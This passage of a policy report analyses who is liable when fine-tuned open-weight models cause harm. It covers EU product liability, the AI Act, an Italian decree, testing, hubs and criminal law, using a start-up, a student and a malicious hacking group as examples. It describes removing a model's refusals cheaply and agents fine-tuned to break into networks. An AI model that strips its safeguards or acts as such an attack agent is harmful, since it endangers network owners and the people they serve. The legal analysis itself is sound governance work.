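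The Directive has no special test for when fine-tuning is substantial. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's definition should apply, so that any new provider under the Act would also be a new manufacturer. This would be simple, but if courts followed the Commission's one-third threshold, few fine-tuners would count as manufacturers. The EU's general product safety rules would probably cover more of them. Under those rules, a change is substantial if the original risk assessment didn't foresee it, it increases the risk or changes the hazard, and the end user didn't make it. Removing a model's safeguards could easily qualify.

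The Directive also limits a modifier's liability to the part of the product that the modification affected. That limit works for a car with new brakes but is much harder to apply to fine-tuning, which may change billions of weights slightly and leave no separate part to examine.

Many victims of a hacking agent could not claim under the Directive anyway. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The companies that the malicious group attacked would have to rely on national law. A patient injured because an attack shut down a hospital's systems might have a claim. But product liability suits accidents better than attacks, because an agent that breaks into networks exactly as its makers intended is not obviously defective.

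### Proving that the fine-tuning was the cause

The joint testing that Hacker and Holweg propose would also help a court decide who caused the harm. The fine-tuner is responsible if only the derivative produces the harmful result, and the upstream developer is responsible if the base model produces it too. If both contributed, a court could make them jointly and severally liable, so the victim could claim the full amount from either.

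Suppose the harmful result is a successful attack on a test network, and testers make 200 attempts with each model. If the base model never succeeds and the fine-tuned model succeeds 60 times, the fine-tuning accounts for the successes. If the base model succeeds 50 times and the fine-tuned model 60, the fine-tuning may have added nothing, because a gap that small could easily be luck. If the base model succeeds 50 times and the fine-tuned model 120, both developers contributed.

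The results also depend on whether the testers leave the base model's safeguards on. The base model might score 0 because it refuses every request, and 60 once someone has removed its refusals. If the student's derivative also scores 60, it has removed the protection without adding any skill. Testers should run the base model both ways. A court would still have to decide whether the upstream developer should have expected someone to remove the refusals.

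Germany's new Product Liability Act helps victims get evidence. A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product is defective if the defendant refuses, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The court can also order third parties, such as suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence, although their refusal doesn't create a presumption of defect. A victim of the start-up's agent could therefore seek evidence from the upstream developer too. It is less clear what would happen to someone like the student, who kept no records to disclose.

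Outside the Directive, victims usually still have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it, which Hacker and Holweg think left a significant gap. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back. One Green member of the European Parliament compared AI to a household product: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

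Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence and a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut.

### When the fine-tuner cannot pay

Liability encourages care only if the person has something to lose. In the earlier example, the student's untested agent created $1,000 of expected damage. If she has $5,000 in savings, a court could collect no more than that, and the 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it costs her only $5 on average. She therefore has no financial reason to spend $500 on a test. The malicious group has even less reason to worry, because a court that cannot reach its members cannot collect anything from them.

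Compulsory insurance would solve part of this problem, because the insurer would pay the victim and have a reason to ask for a test before selling the policy. Italy's decree already lets victims claim directly from a defendant's liability insurer. But an insurer would have to charge the student at least $1,000 to cover the expected damage, and she would probably stop publishing or not buy the policy. Insurance is more realistic for the start-up.

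The Directive also allows victims to turn to national compensation schemes when the liable party is insolvent, but these schemes don't make fine-tuners more careful.

Joint liability shifts the cost to whichever party has money, usually the upstream developer or the company that sells the finished product. According to the *EU product liability directive 101* chart, a very small software supplier can agree with the maker of the final product that the maker won't recover damages from it. The victim can still get full compensation from the maker.

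### Two proposals for modified models

Leyi Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model. A user calls on abilities that the model already has, while a fine-tuner changes what the model can do and how risky it is. Zhang therefore proposes "capability reconfiguration liability", which has five elements:

- responsibility based on the fine-tuner's ability to control the model;
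- a duty of care that lasts throughout the fine-tuning process and changes with it;
- a separate set of rules on liability for training data;
- an objective test of whether the fine-tuner should have foreseen a new capability;
- compulsory disclosure of risks and keeping of records.

The proposal responds to four risks: fine-tuning can compound a model's existing biases, its effects can spill over into other abilities, the fine-tuned model may not suit the setting where someone uses it, and responsibility can be split among several parties. The SWE-RL experiment, in which training on software repair also improved a model's mathematics, looks like a case of spillover. The objective test would be difficult to apply in such cases, because a fine-tuner who has read that study should expect some side effects but not necessarily a particular one.

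Zhang finds that the EU has begun to move in this direction with its rules on substantial modification, while China's rules on generative AI have no specific way to assign responsibility to fine-tuners. The focus on control fits fine-tuning well, but makers lose control of a model once they publish it. The student could be fully responsible for her training choices and still be unable to stop anyone from using the model.

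Hacker and Holweg focus on evidence. Besides joint testing, they propose a voluntary repository where upstream developers deposit the original versions of their models. If a developer had not deposited its original model, a new law could presume that this model was at fault. The developer could rebut the presumption with documentation, or by showing evidence to a neutral third party in confidence. A second voluntary database would record the main features of modified models.

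The presumption gives upstream developers a reason to deposit their models. Fine-tuners gain nothing similar from registering, except a way to show that they act responsibly. The start-up might register to reassure its clients, but the other two would not appear in the database. Lawmakers could extend the presumption to commercial fine-tuners who hadn't registered, but registration would then hardly be voluntary.

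### What the upstream developer could foresee

An upstream developer that publishes its weights knows that people will modify them. Hacker and Holweg cite an Ohio court's 1995 ruling that a manufacturer isn't responsible for every misuse of its product, but that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a defect. They think an upstream developer should generally not be liable for risks that come only from someone else's changes, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.

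Teichmann argues for a lighter burden on open developers because they lose control of their models. One reply is that they chose to give up that control. A developer that published the weights when it could have offered the model through its own servers accepted that it wouldn't be able to withdraw them. The developer is also likely to have more money and expertise than the people who modify its models.

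The simplest step the original developer could take before release is to forbid dangerous modifications in the licence. The start-up would comply, the student might not read the licence, and the malicious group would ignore it. Williams and colleagues note that a contract can also decide who bears the cost of a claim. A small firm should read such a clause carefully, because it might be promising to reimburse a much larger company.

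The developer could also leave a safety margin. With the earlier figures of a line at 60 and a possible gain of 15 points, it would not publish the weights of a model that scored above 45. Of these measures, only this one would limit the malicious group, because the group would have to start from a weaker model, but so would everyone else, including the start-up. Williams and colleagues worry that strict upstream duties would lead developers to forbid modification altogether. They also point out that a developer could get around the rules by setting up a subsidiary to do the training it was not allowed to do itself.

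The last measure is a clear warning about which modifications are risky. A warning would help the student most, and would make it easier to show that she should have known the risks.

None of these measures helps much after the weights are public. The maker of a faulty kettle can recall it through shops and customers, but a model's developer usually doesn't know who has the file. Gomes notes that software such as Ollama lets people run small models on their own computers, without any monitoring. If 100,000 people downloaded a model and 99% deleted it on request, 1,000 copies would remain, and any of them could be uploaded again. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. A recall can therefore slow the spread of a dangerous model among careful users, who are the least likely to misuse it.

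### Hubs, hosts and businesses that use the model

Companies between the fine-tuner and the victim are often easier to find, and they usually have money. Under the Product Liability Directive, when a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer, the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product can already be liable instead. According to the European Parliament's summary, this is to make sure that consumers get compensation for products from abroad.

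Distributors and some online platforms can also become liable, typically if they fail to name a responsible business in the EU or their own supplier within a month. This gives commercial marketplaces a reason to know who their sellers are. It would do little about the malicious group's free upload, because a European who downloads the model directly from a hub is not buying from an importer. But if a European company built the model into a product, the victim could claim from that company.

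Hacker and Holweg would extend duties like those in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to AI hosting services. Hubs and hosts might have to moderate what they carry, report on their moderation, and let people flag harmful models. A hub could show the student the complaint and suspend her model the same day. A cloud host could stop running the malicious group's service, though the group could move to another host or its own machines.

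The main danger is that hubs would remove too many models. Checking whether a complaint is justified takes an expert, while a hub can delete a model in seconds and rarely loses anything by doing so. Security tools would be especially likely to be removed, because a hub could easily mistake them for attackers' tools. A right of appeal, with a deadline for the hub's answer, would reduce the problem.

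Businesses that use a derivative control what the agent can access, which neither the fine-tuner nor the hub does. A company can give the agent read-only permissions, require approval for risky steps and switch it off. Teichmann describes similar duties in the AI Act, which requires businesses using high-risk systems to provide human oversight, keep logs for at least six months and stop using a system that poses a risk.

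The AI Act's high-risk rules don't fit general agents very well. A system is high-risk mainly because of its intended use, such as recruitment or medical treatment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that turns a general-purpose system into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But an office agent with broad permissions might start ranking job applicants even though nobody set it up to do so, and CERRE finds it unclear who would then be responsible. An agent that repairs software is usually not high-risk at all, even if it is very good at breaking into networks.

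Duties on these businesses would work well for ordinary accidents but would not help when the attackers are also the users, as with the malicious group.

### Criminal law, and the cases so far

Breaking into a network is already a crime, so prosecutors can charge a malicious group for its attacks without a new offence. They also don't have to prove how much computation the group used or how its model scored on a test. But the group's members are hard to find, and hard to arrest if they are in a country that won't extradite them.

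Lawmakers could also make it a crime to create or alter a dangerous model. Italy's decree covers people who unlawfully alter a high-risk AI system, or leave out its compulsory safeguards, if this endangers life or safety. Because it is limited to high-risk systems, it would probably not cover someone who modified an open coding model. In the UK, a 2025 government bill that Williams and colleagues cite would criminalise AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Such a model has no legitimate purpose, which makes the offence fairly easy to define. But a model optimised to break into networks may belong to a security firm that uses it for defence, and an offence based on the model alone would cover that firm too.

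Hacker and Holweg would limit criminal liability to people who violated a fundamental duty and whose systems someone used for a serious offence. The student might be guilty if she ignored repeated warnings, but probably not for failing to test. Prison would be a harsh response to an honest mistake, and the fear of it would discourage many careful people from publishing.

We found no enforcement action or court case against a fine-tuner. This is weak evidence that none exists, because most legal writing on the subject is about European statutes, and a search of court records, especially American ones, might well turn one up. The autocomplete case concerned a company's own software, not a modified model. European cases may be rare because the rules are new and few fine-tuners count as providers.

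The table summarises how the five approaches would affect the three fine-tuners.

| Approach | Careful start-up | Careless student | Malicious group abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on the fine-tuner | Complies and bears the cost | Covered if she should have known, but may never hear of the duty | Ignores them |
| Liability after harm | Has a business to lose and can buy insurance | Probably exempt from product liability, and could pay little for negligence | Courts can't collect |
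| Duties on the upstream developer | Has weaker base models to choose from | Warnings may prevent a mistake | Only a safety margin limits it |
| Duties on intermediaries | Identity checks, and perhaps wrongful removal | A hub can contact her and suspend the model | Loses an account and moves elsewhere |
| Criminal law | Little effect if the offence is narrow | Probably not guilty without warnings | Guilty, but hard to arrest |

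### Do duties on small actors stop only the law-abiding?

The malicious group ignores most of the rules in the table, while the start-up bears the cost of complying with nearly all of them. Critics can therefore argue that duties on small fine-tuners slow down defenders and leave attackers unaffected. Williams and colleagues accept part of this. They say regulation often burdens small companies disproportionately, and that some might leave the market or never enter it, while others might not comply. They also give the example of a security firm that modifies a model to improve its defences.

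A capability trigger can be especially hard on such firms, because their agents need hacking skill too. If the start-up released a new version every month and each needed a $50,000 assessment, it would pay $600,000 a year, which could easily close a ten-person company. A compulsory review of 30 or 60 days before each release could be worse. Attackers could use a newly published base model immediately, while the start-up waited for permission to use it to find the flaws first.

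Gomes also worries about how restrictions would affect countries with little AI infrastructure. Research he cites found that only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and that 30 of those have the chips that AI needs. Companies elsewhere often depend on smaller open models that they can run on ordinary servers. If European or American duties led developers to stop publishing these models, people with no say in the rules would lose access.

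Supporters of duties can reply that the rules are mainly for people like the student, who means no harm and would probably follow a simple instruction if she knew about it. Williams and colleagues note that direct duties would tell well-meaning fine-tuners what to do. Following a recognised code can also help the start-up in court, where Hacker and Holweg think it may be evidence of reasonable care.

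Duties on careful people can also make attacks harder, because attackers download what other people publish. The effect depends on what the fine-tuner added. If the student only removed the safeguards, her model saves the group very little, since a determined attacker can easily do that alone, and others have done it to a large model for under $200. If she also added skill through a training run like DeepSWE's, her model saves the group about $28,000 of computing time and the expertise to use it. The case for a duty to test before publishing is therefore stronger for training that adds skill than for removing safeguards.

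The rules can also avoid much of the burden on defenders. The regulator could assess the start-up's agent once, then let the start-up release its monthly updates without another assessment until the agent makes a large gain in hacking skill. If one full assessment a year was enough, the start-up's annual cost would fall from $600,000 to $50,000. That is still a lot for a small firm, and a public fund could pay part of it.

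Nobody knows how many small developers would stop publishing under rules like these, and Williams and colleagues list the economic effects among the questions that need more research. The number probably depends more on the kind of duty than on whether there is one. An hour of filling in a form and comparing refusals would not stop many people, but a two-month wait for approval would stop a lot of useful work.
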